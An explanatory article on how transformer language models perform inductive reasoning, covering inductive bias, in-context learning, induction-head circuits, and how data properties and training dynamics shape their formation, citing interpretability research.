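# Where inductive reasoning in transformer language models comes from, and what inductive biases contribute

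## What induction is and how a transformer predicts text

Inductive reasoning is the step from particular examples to a general rule, or to the next case, when the examples do not logically guarantee the result. Transformer language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, can take that step within a single prompt, although their basic training consists only of predicting text. Here is a small instance, with the last line left for the reader to finish:

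```
lamp river lamp
copper seven copper
pillow engine
```

Most people write "pillow". The first and third words of each line match, a pattern that researchers call ABA, and the meanings of the words don't help to reveal it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave prompts of this kind to Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They drew the words at random and used either ABA or ABB as the pattern. After two solved examples, the model got the third right 95% of the time. Because the words were random, the model couldn't rely on associations it had learned in training, such as "butter" often following "bread".

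In deduction, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all human beings are mortal and Madonna is a human being, then Madonna has to be mortal. The conclusion is certain, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, it only unpacks information already in the premises. An inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, so it can be false even when all of them are true. For example, one may infer that all cats are cute because the cats Amy, Sally and Polly are, but the next cat may not be. (What, if anything, justifies the inference is an old philosophical problem, usually credited to David Hume.) Induction also doesn't have to produce a stated law. Someone who writes "pillow" has made an inductive inference even if they never thought of the words "repeat the first item", and it is fair to apply the same standard to a model.

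### Why every learner needs a bias

The two solved lines fit the rule "repeat the first word", but they also fit the rule "repeat whichever of the first two words comes earlier in the alphabet". The two rules give different answers on the last line, where the alphabetical rule gives "engine".

Another example or two could eliminate the alphabetical rule, but many others would still fit. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 words, and a rule is any table that assigns a third word to every ordered pair of different words. Each table has 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. Two examples fix two of them, which leaves 100^9,898 tables that fit the evidence. Exactly one in a hundred of those tables puts "pillow" after "pillow engine", and the same fraction puts "engine" or any other given word there. A learner that treated all the remaining tables alike could do no better than guess at random. More examples would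 help only if one of them contained the pair in question.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some of the many rules that fit its data over the others. The term is neutral. In their 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. They also distinguish representational bias, which determines the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it reaches them. In a neural network, much of the representational bias comes from the architecture and much of the procedural bias from the training procedure.

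One candidate for a good bias is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, point out that inductive questions usually have many valid answers and that the simplest are often the most useful. "All cats are cute" and "every animal whose name ends in *y* is cute" both fit the evidence about Amy, Sally and Polly, but hardly anyone would bother to test the second.

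A language model involves two stages of learning. The training process learns from an enormous body of text, and the finished model then learns from the prompt, here two lines of three words. The finished model's bias comes partly from training. If repetition is common in the training text and alphabetical patterns are rare, the model may favour repetition for that reason alone, whatever its architecture would otherwise have favoured.

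"Induction" also appears in the name of a component, the induction head. An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier words to later ones, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains the name as an analogy with inductive reasoning, in which seeing B follow A once makes B more likely to follow A again. But the analogy is limited. Strict word-matching cannot help with the prompt above, because "engine" has not occurred before. Inductive bias also doesn't require attention heads, since even fitting a straight line to a scatter of points involves a strong one. So finding induction heads in a model does not show how well it infers rules in general, or which rules it prefers.

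### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (Treating each word of the prompt above as one token is close enough.) At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next and computes a loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 if $p$ is one half and 4.6 if $p$ is one in a hundred. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that define the network, to lower the average loss. This process rewards finding rules only where they make the next token easier to predict.

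Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lay out the steps in between. Each position in the text has its own vector, or list of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers. The running vector is the residual stream. Every layer $\ell$ adds to it twice:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

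Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it leaves the previous layer, Attn is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $\ell$, and MLP is a block called a multilayer perceptron. Each component adds its output to the stream rather than replacing it, so the final state is the sum of the original encoding and every component's output. (The equations omit a rescaling step.) Researchers can therefore ask how much a single head contributed, a question that would be much less clear in a network without this additive structure.

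Attention heads do the moving of information between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$, by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one:

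$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights and writes the result, after one more matrix multiplication, into the stream at position $t$. Suppose the scaled scores for three positions are 4, 0 and 0. The weights come out at about 96% for the first position and just under 2% for each of the others, so the head has in effect copied from a single place. The query and key settle where it copies from, and the value settles what it copies. A head can thus match on one property of a token and carry away a different one.

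The MLP blocks work on each position separately, transforming what is already in the stream there and often supplying stored facts. Information from the first two lines of the ABA prompt can therefore reach the last line only through attention heads.

Researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour have many attention heads to search. The smallest model in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) has 70 million parameters and 48 heads across 6 layers, while a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,024 heads across 32 layers. Researchers look for a circuit, which is a set of components that produce the behaviour together, along with the connections that carry information between them. The standard check is ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what gets worse.

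Setting a head's output to zero is the crudest way to do this, and it can mislead because later layers may never have received a zero there in training and may malfunction as a result. Yin and Steinhardt prefer mean ablation, in which they replace the head's output with its average over a set of task prompts. This keeps what the head usually contributes and removes what is specific to the current prompt. If accuracy then falls, the model depended on the head. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the head is unimportant, since another head may be doing the same job. A head can also partly serve two functions, so removing it damages both. To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt rerun their tests without ablating the heads that rank in the top 2% for the other function.

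### Learning from the prompt, and two ways to measure it

After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the prompt, or context, changes from one use to the next. A correct answer can come from either the weights or the prompt. In-weights learning stores an input-output relation in the weights during training, so the prompt doesn't have to show it. For example, a model can learn the capital of France this way. In-context learning is adaptation to a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The general skill of using a prompt is still stored in the weights, but the particular task comes from the examples.

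It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether an answer came from in-context or in-weights learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) designed a test to isolate each in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to supply. To test in-context learning, they showed four examples each of two characters that had never appeared in training. They randomly reassigned the labels 0 and 1 to these characters in every sequence, so the weights could not contain the answer, and guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they kept the labels from training but left the queried character out of the context, so the examples did not help. Guessing would then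 be right about once in 1,600 tries.

"In-context learning" is ambiguous because researchers measure it in two ways. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new cases a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, tested 19 tasks with 100 prompts each, and each prompt contained ten examples followed by one new input. Olsson and colleagues instead compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. They chose this measure because it is more general, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt flip the sign of this measure so that higher means better, and suggest calling it the token-loss difference, which is a better name than "in-context learning score".

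The token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy can diverge. Five hundred tokens into a novel, a model can use the characters' names and the narrator's style to predict text without inferring any rule from worked examples. The token-loss difference also ignores improvement that is uniform across a text. A model with losses of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th has a difference of 0.4, and so does a far better model with losses of 2.5 and 2.1. In Yin and Steinhardt's experiments on models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads harmed the token-loss difference more than ablating a different group of heads did, but ablating that other group harmed few-shot accuracy far more. A claim that some component "drives in-context learning" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure the component affected.

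### From triples to grids

ABA is one of the easiest rules to find. For harder cases, many researchers use ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the first two versions, in which a solver sees a handful of paired grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle reproduced in Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), the rule is to shrink the big object and give it the colour of the dots scattered around it. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The third version replaces the paired grids with small games that have no instructions, so the solver must find out how each game works and what counts as winning by acting in it.

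A correct answer on the triples or the grids leaves most of the model's behavior unexplained. Some set of components turns "pillow engine" into "pillow", and it should be possible to identify them. Those components did not exist when training began, so the text, the architecture, or both led to them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and favored varied data as the explanation. The model's choice of "pillow" rather than "engine" also needs explaining, and it might reflect a general preference for simple rules or just a habit learned from human writing. Current models have also had further training that rewards correct answers, and they can compute at length before they reply. These changes may give them new ways of finding rules, or may mostly help them use the ones they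 already learned from next-token prediction.

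## Induction heads: predicting by finding earlier matches

If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found the circuit that does this in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks.

### The circuit, step by step

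In this example, each word of the text "Mrs Dursley smiled at Mrs" is one token. Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position encodes only the token at that position.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity across. The stream at "Dursley" now holds both the token "Dursley" and a record that "Mrs" preceded it.
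2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, the final "Mrs". It computes its keys from the records, so the key at "Dursley" encodes "Mrs".
3. The query matches the key at "Dursley" and no other, and the softmax puts nearly all the attention there.
4. The value at that position encodes the position's own token. The head writes "Dursley" into the stream at the final "Mrs", which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

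In an induction head, each key describes the previous token, so a query for "Mrs" matches the word after it. This takes two layers, because in a one-layer model the key at "Dursley" can depend only on "Dursley", and no head can detect that the word once followed "Mrs". One-layer models do copy, but they rely on associations stored in the weights for particular tokens, of the form "A appeared earlier and B is the current token, so C is likely". The induction circuit doesn't use such associations and works the same way for any token.

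To check this, Elhage and colleagues repeated a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary three times. Knowledge of English couldn't help with such a text, yet the induction heads still attended to the right places. When the current token had not occurred earlier, they attended to a special token at the start of the text and added almost nothing to the prediction.

Induction heads can work in at least one other way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Because the mechanism can vary, and because weights are much harder to interpret in large models with MLP blocks, they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match (prefix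 matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying).

Researchers can run that test on any model. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much of each head's attention went to the expected positions. About 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or higher, and a few scored up to 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. They treat the score as a proxy because it measures what a head attends to, but not how the model produces that pattern.

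### How much of in-context learning it explains

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads supply most of the token-loss difference in transformers of every size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They offered six lines of evidence, and the table shows how they graded each one for the claim that induction heads account for *most* of this difference. A dash means the line offers no evidence for that kind of model.

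| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the improvement appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| An architectural change shifts both together | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads removes the improvement | strong, causal | medium, causal | – |
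| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | plausibility |
| The mechanism accounts for the behaviour | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones on every measure | – | – | analogy |

Ablation provides the best evidence. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP blocks, because attention and MLP layers may produce the effect jointly. No ablations were done on the full-scale models.

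The architectural change was a neat idea. If the circuit needs two layers only because the keys must include the preceding token, then a model that gets such keys for free should need only one. So Olsson and colleagues let every head blend each key with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. One-layer models with these "smeared" keys developed the large token-loss difference that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is the minimum needed for the improvement, though larger models might also use something else.

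For large models, the main evidence is that induction heads appear during the same short stretch of training in which the token-loss difference rises from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a common cause could explain both. Perhaps the model first learns to use one layer's output in the next during this period, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so two changes could look simultaneous when they were not.

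Causal tests on larger models came later. When Crosbie and Shutova ablated the 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B with the highest matching scores, its accuracy at recognising repeated letter patterns from ten examples fell from 91.3% to 59.7%. Ablating random heads reduced it to 85.9%. This test measured few-shot accuracy, so it doesn't settle the claim about the token-loss difference. Barez and colleagues report that newer work describes induction in large models as a computation spread over many interacting features, or recurring patterns of activation, with the heads as only one part.

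### What the circuit computes

The rule "find the earlier match and copy what followed" doesn't fully describe what an induction head does. If "Mrs" has occurred five times with three different successors, the head has to divide its attention somehow, and if "Mrs" is new, its attention still has to go somewhere. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact resulting prediction for a simplified two-layer transformer.

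Their sequences come from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. Each sequence has its own randomly drawn table of probabilities, so the weights cannot store these probabilities and the model must estimate them from the sequence. The obvious way to estimate them is to count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ tokens. This means finding every earlier place where the same $k$ tokens occurred and counting what followed. Counting works well when there are many matches, but when $k$ is large there may be only one or two, and any token that has not yet followed those $k$ tokens gets a probability of zero.

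In the simplified transformer, the first layer has $k$ heads. One copies the token one place back, the next copies the token two places back, and so on, so that every position holds a record of the $k$ tokens before it. A single head in the second layer compares each record with the last $k$ tokens of the sequence. It adds $\beta_1$ to a position's score if the most recent tokens agree, $\beta_2$ if the tokens before those agree, and so on. The softmax then exponentiates the scores, and every position contributes its weight to the token it holds. The probability that token $m$ comes next is

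$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M}\, N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M}\, N_M}$$

Here $M$ is the set of places where a position's record agrees with the current context. $N_M$ is the number of positions that agree in exactly those places, and $N_M(m)$ is the number of those positions that hold token $m$. $\beta_M$ is the sum of the scores for the places in $M$, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With $k=2$ there are four possible sets: both tokens agree, only the more recent one does, only the older one does, or neither does.

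If the $\beta$ values are very large, exact matches outweigh everything else and the formula reduces to counting. At moderate values, partial matches also contribute, but with less weight than exact ones. D'Angelo and colleagues call this soft context matching.

The terms with $\kappa$ come from a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the text. In the simplified transformer, its vector is an equal blend of every token in the vocabulary, so any attention it receives adds the same small amount to each of them. Statisticians call these amounts pseudo-counts because they act like imaginary observations. Elhage and colleagues had seen similar behaviour, with attention going to the start token when nothing matched, but here that attention also changes the prediction.

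### A sequence of ten letters

Take the sequence a b a b c a c c b a, and let one token of context count, so $k=1$. The current token is a. Let an exact match weigh 9 and a non-match 1, and let the start token add 1 for each of the three letters. (In the formula, $e^{\beta_1}=9$ and $e^{\kappa}=3$.) Nine positions have a predecessor:

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
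| Preceding token | a | b | a | b | c | a | c | c | b |
| Token | b | a | b | c | a | c | c | b | a |
| Weight | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Plain counting uses only the three positions that follow an a. They hold b, b and c, so b gets a probability of 2/3, c gets 1/3 and a gets 0. The circuit instead adds up matches, non-matches and pseudo-counts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a&:\; 0\times 9 + 3\times 1 + 1 = 4\\
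b&:\; 2\times 9 + 1\times 1 + 1 = 20\\
c&:\; 1\times 9 + 2\times 1 + 1 = 12
\end{aligned}
$$

The total is 36, so the probabilities are 20/36 for b, 12/36 for c and 4/36 for a. The order is the same as before, but a now has a nonzero probability. If the next token is a, the circuit's loss is 2.2, while plain counting's is infinite. If the next token is b, the circuit's loss is slightly higher than plain counting's, 0.59 instead of 0.41.

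Laplace's rule, a much older remedy for zero counts, adds one to the count of every possible outcome. Here it gives b a probability of (2+1)/(3+3) = 1/2, c 1/3 and a 1/6. The circuit's additions are smaller and uneven. In units of one exact match, it adds 4/9 to a, 2/9 to b and 3/9 to c, for a total of one observation, while Laplace's rule adds three.

The circuit moves closer to Laplace's rule if each pseudo-count weighs as much as an exact match. With 9 added per letter, the sums become 12, 28 and 20 out of 60, which gives b a probability of 0.47. The non-matches still slightly affect the result. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that this effect vanishes as the match weight and the pseudo-counts grow together, so the circuit's answer converges to Laplace's. Other ratios of pseudo-count to match weight give the same rule with a different constant in place of one.

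Splitting each match's weight of 9 into 8 and 1 divides the total of 36 into three parts. The three eights make 24 and are distributed according to the plain counts after a. The nine ones are distributed according to the overall frequency of each letter, and the remaining 3 are uniform. So the prediction is two-thirds plain counting, a quarter overall frequency and a twelfth uniform guessing. Engineers built language models from such blends long before transformers, under the name Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, but they fixed the proportions in advance, while the circuit's proportions depend on the sequence. If the current token had never appeared before, the share for plain counting would be zero and the prediction would fall back on the overall frequencies without a separate rule. With $k=2$ or more, the circuit also uses matches with a gap in them, which the older method ignores.

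The weights 9, 1 and 1 are an inductive bias. The ten letters do not determine them, so a trained model gets them from the sequences it trained on.

### Whether trained models do the same

A theoretical construction shows only what a transformer could do. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore trained two-layer models on sequences with two tokens of context and a vocabulary of five, and compared their predictions with the true probabilities.

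In one set of sequences, the next-token probabilities after each context were drawn independently, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely, which makes Laplace's rule the best possible predictor. The hand-built circuit with $\beta=100$ and no start token did as badly as plain counting on short sequences. With a moderate $\beta$ it came close to Laplace's rule, and with a start token it came close even at $\beta=100$. Trained models did about as well, spreading attention over partial matches when they had no start token and using pseudo-counts when they had one.

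In another set, contexts that ended in the same token had related probabilities. Predictions for a rare context could therefore use evidence from others with the same ending, and adding a fixed constant was no longer the best policy. The trained models and the hand-built circuit both beat every constant the researchers tried. The circuit had only two adjustable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, but matched fully adjustable models. The models gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token than on the older one, as expected from how the sequences were made. A standard two-layer transformer, with an MLP block and ordinary additive streams, showed the same attention patterns. One head copied from one place back, another copied from two places back, and a later head spread its attention over full and partial matches.

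This is strong evidence for the formula in small models, although the experimenters set parts of the models by hand. They fixed the start token's vector at the neutral blend, and in one of the models without a start token they initialised the first layer to copy, so training only had to discover the matching. Whether the formula holds in deep models or on natural text remains open. The estimator is not unique to attention. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a result that a single layer of Mamba, which has no attention heads, can implement Laplace's rule for Markov chains.

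The matching in these experiments tests strictly whether two tokens are the same, because the token names are arbitrary. Swapping a and c throughout a sequence produces one that is equally likely, so the data give no basis for treating b as closer to c than to a. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that an idealised training process with a symmetric starting point preserves this symmetry, which leaves the matching layer able to distinguish only "same" from "different". In English, however, what follows "April" is decent evidence about what follows "June", so looser matching can help a model trained on English make predictions.

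### Repeats, near matches and rules without repetition

Random repeated tokens are the ideal case, but they require sharp attention. After 1,000 non-matching positions, a single match with a weight of 9 would get less than 1% of the attention, and it would need a weight of about 10,000 to get 90%. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the match's score only has to rise from 2.2 to 9.2, which a head can readily do. The heads in Llama-3-8B that put 98% of their attention on the right token are close to pure copying.

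Repetition gets harder when a token has had several successors and the right one depends on what came before. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, took eight random tokens, put them in four different orders, and shuffled eight copies of each order into one long sequence. Looking one token back is not enough here, since the same token has different successors in different orders. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, nevertheless learned to predict the sequences. Induction heads in earlier layers attended to all the past successors more or less alike, while some in later layers picked out the successors from the right order. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and badly damaged the third, whereas ablating an equal number of other heads did little.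 (They set the outputs to zero, the cruder form of ablation, though the comparison with other heads makes up for some of that.)

They also disabled a single head that attended one token back and measured the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost entirely lost its preference for those from the matching context. In the simplest version of the circuit, disabling the first head would have ended the matching, so other heads presumably still supplied the identity of the preceding token. Saanum and colleagues conclude that one-step-back heads, chained over several layers, pass along information from progressively further back. A deep model may therefore build up longer contexts layer by layer, whereas the two-layer construction uses a separate head for each distance.

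The same distinction showed up in English. One prompt mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ended "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a later induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally. The pattern held on average over 32 such prompts.

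Literal matching also produces characteristic mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed, their models got worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they now predicted "Dursley" again. This is an ordinary inductive error, in which a pattern that held in earlier cases fails in the next one.

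Near matches can also involve tokens that are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues wrote lines that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for the combination, such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2". In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type and often skipped lines that shared a word but had the wrong combination. The same head scored 0.94 for prefix matching on random tokens. It can do both because if earlier layers give "April" and "June" similar vectors, the head treats them as a match. These results show that induction heads can match loosely, but they come from a few chosen heads in one model and don't show how often this happens.

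Literal matching finds nothing on the ABA prompt, so a circuit with one token of context gives every position the same weight and predicts each candidate in proportion to its overall frequency. If we leave out line breaks and pseudo-counts, "copper" gets 2/7 because it appears twice among the seven candidates, and the right answer, "pillow", gets 1/7.

A rule whose answers never appear in the prompt is harder still. After "hot cold, early late, tall", the natural continuation is "short". Every count for "short" is zero, so the formula gives it only its pseudo-count, the same as "purple" or any other word absent from the prompt. Further pairs of opposites would not change that. With looser matching, a head could treat "tall" like "hot" because both open a pair, but it would then attend to "cold" and copy it. To get "short", some component has to carry over the relation between "hot" and "cold"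 instead of the word "cold" itself.

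## How induction heads form during training

A transformer starts training with random weights, so it has to learn even literal copying. At first, none of its attention heads matches the current token to earlier occurrences. The architecture can implement induction heads, and ordinary text contains plenty of repetition, but these facts alone don't explain why training produces the circuit or why it forms when it does.

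### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads and most of the token-loss difference appear during a short stretch of training, from about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, after which the difference stayed constant. This happened in models of every size except those with one layer, and it shows up as a small bump in the training loss. Before this stretch, according to Barez and colleagues, a model relies on how common tokens are in general and gains nothing from having seen "Mrs Dursley" earlier in the text. The change is sharper in small experiments with a single task, where the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops.

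The timing of the jump probably depends more on how the model learns than on any especially instructive text in the window. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated how much individual training samples contributed to the formation of induction heads, and found that the influential samples were spread evenly over the whole of training. When the researchers moved influential samples from earlier or later stages into the window, those samples also worked. When they masked 95% of the samples in the window, the heads still developed.

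### A task small enough for a proof

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how induction heads form in a setting simple enough to allow proofs. The model reads a list of $N$ items, each followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and must output its label. Items and labels are random vectors, drawn afresh for every list, so memorizing pairs from earlier lists doesn't help. The model has two layers with one attention head each and no MLP blocks. Each head writes its output to its own section of the residual stream, so different pieces of information never overlap.

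If the vectors have length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, which is 280,000 for $D=100$. Yet 19 numbers describe all of them at every moment of training. The proof relies on symmetry:

1. Rotate all the items and labels by the same amount. The vectors have no preferred direction, so the rotated data are exactly as likely as the original data.
2. The average gradient, which is the direction in which training pushes the weights, must therefore respect the same symmetry.
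3. Very few matrices do. A block of weights that compares items with items can only be a multiple of the identity matrix, which takes one number to describe. A block that compares positions needs two, one for "same position" and one for "the other half of the pair".
4. Training starts with all weights at zero, which fits this pattern, and every step preserves it.

In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and together they make up the induction circuit. The first, $\alpha$, sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it. The second, $\beta$, sets how strongly the final item attends to the label carrying a matching record. The third, $\gamma$, sets how strongly the output copies what that attention retrieved. When the researchers trained only these three, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

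The three numbers emerge in the reverse of the order the circuit uses them. At the start, both heads spread their attention over everything, so the second head outputs an average of the whole list. The right label's share of that average is proportional to $1/N$, which is enough for the output to begin copying, and $\gamma$ emerges after a time proportional to $N$. Better matching now helps somewhat, but the first head is still averaging, so each label carries only a weak signal from its own item. The two dilutions multiply, so $\beta$ takes a time proportional to $N^2$ to emerge. Once it has, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and emerges quickly.

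This explains the suddenness well. Each part of the circuit is nearly useless without the others, so progress is slow until the last parts reinforce one another. The explanation also predicts that doubling the length of the list quadruples the wait.

The timing proof needs extra assumptions, such as perfectly perpendicular vectors and a query that always refers to the last pair. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained more ordinary transformers, with MLP blocks and the usual rescaling, on nearly the same task. They measured the time to reach 5% accuracy and found that it grew as

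$$T \propto V^{0.79}\,N^{2.25}$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens. Doubling the number of pairs made the wait about 4.8 times as long, which is close to the factor of four in the proof. The order of emergence carried over less clearly, since both attention patterns seemed to develop at the same time.

### When memorization gets there first

In real text, a model can sometimes predict the next word without checking the context. "Alan" often comes before "Turing", for example, and the model can store that pair in its weights. Whether it learns to use the context may depend on how well such stored pairs predict the next word.

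Chan and colleagues studied this with their handwritten characters. They kept each character's label fixed throughout training in most experiments, so the model could either memorize the labels or look them up among the eight examples. They then varied the data:

- **Burstiness.** In a bursty sequence, the queried character appeared three times among the examples. (A second character also appeared three times, so that choosing the commonest label wouldn't work.) More bursty sequences meant more in-context learning and less in-weights learning.
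- **Many rare classes.** Going from 100 to 1,600 different characters had the same effect, with 90% of the sequences bursty. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of classes.
- **Changing labels.** Giving a character several possible labels, consistent within a sequence, also favoured the context.
- **Varied drawings.** So did using different people's drawings of each character. This made the task harder overall, but it hurt memorization more.

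In these experiments, when one kind of learning improved, the other generally got worse. The exception was data in which a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in English. With the right amount of skew, a single model kept both abilities, memorizing the common characters and looking up the rest.

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and a classifier, and traced the in-context learning to an induction head. The network first slowly learned to guess among the labels in the context. With 32 labels in all and eight in the context, that raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then both attention steps of the induction head appeared abruptly. Reddy proposed that memorization and in-context learning may develop independently, each at its own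 rate, until there is no loss left to reduce. Rare and variable classes slow down memorization, while burstiness speeds up learning from the context.

More recent theory keeps the idea of a race but drops the independence. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the symmetry argument to a class of tasks in which the model sees a list of short blocks of tokens and has to complete the last one. The class includes n-gram tasks, where the model must match a run of several tokens, and multi-hop tasks. In a two-hop task, the list might contain "A B" and "B C" and end with "A", so the model needs two lookups to reach the answer "C".

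For a two-layer model with one head per layer, learning to complete pairs, 28 numbers describe the attention and output weights that matter. Four of them do most of the work. Three are the familiar parts of the induction circuit, and the fourth, $\delta$, links a token directly to its memorized partner. Because $\delta$ is a single step, it grows first, and it then weakens the training signal for the induction circuit. Once a memorized pair gives the right token a probability near one, the loss is close to zero and there is almost nothing left to improve. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that involve rare tokens, which the model cannot memorize, and let $f_v$ be the share of the remaining queries in which the usual partner is wrong. The gradient that reaches the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

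$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. If 10% of queries are rare and 10% of the common ones break their usual association, that is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, or less than a fifth. If every token were common and always had the same partner, it would be zero, and there would be nothing to drive the circuit's formation. Burstiness has the opposite effect. When the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long list, the gradient is $b$ times as large.

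This connects most of the earlier findings. Many rare classes raise $f_r$, changing labels raise $f_v$, and burstiness raises $b$. It also suggests that the competing solutions don't develop independently, because memorization slows the circuit's formation. Conversely, Reddy observed that in-weights learning stopped once the in-context solution had removed most of the loss.

Induction heads compete with simpler strategies as well as with memorized pairs. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained models on sequences from Markov chains, which the models had to infer from the context. They first predicted every token with equal probability, then used the frequency of single tokens in the context, and only later jumped to using pairs of tokens. The paper found evidence that the simpler strategies delayed the final one. Repetition in the training data can speed up learning, but it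 can also encourage a bad shortcut. Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the relevant pair within a sequence made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, even when they tested it on sequences without repeats. With too much repetition, though, models could do well in training by choosing the most frequent value in the list, which doesn't help when every value appears once.

### Which heads form the circuit

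An induction circuit needs heads in two different layers, so a model with three layers and one head per layer can form the circuit in three pairs of layers: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three circuits solve the task. Musat and colleagues varied two of the random starting weights and recorded which circuit formed.

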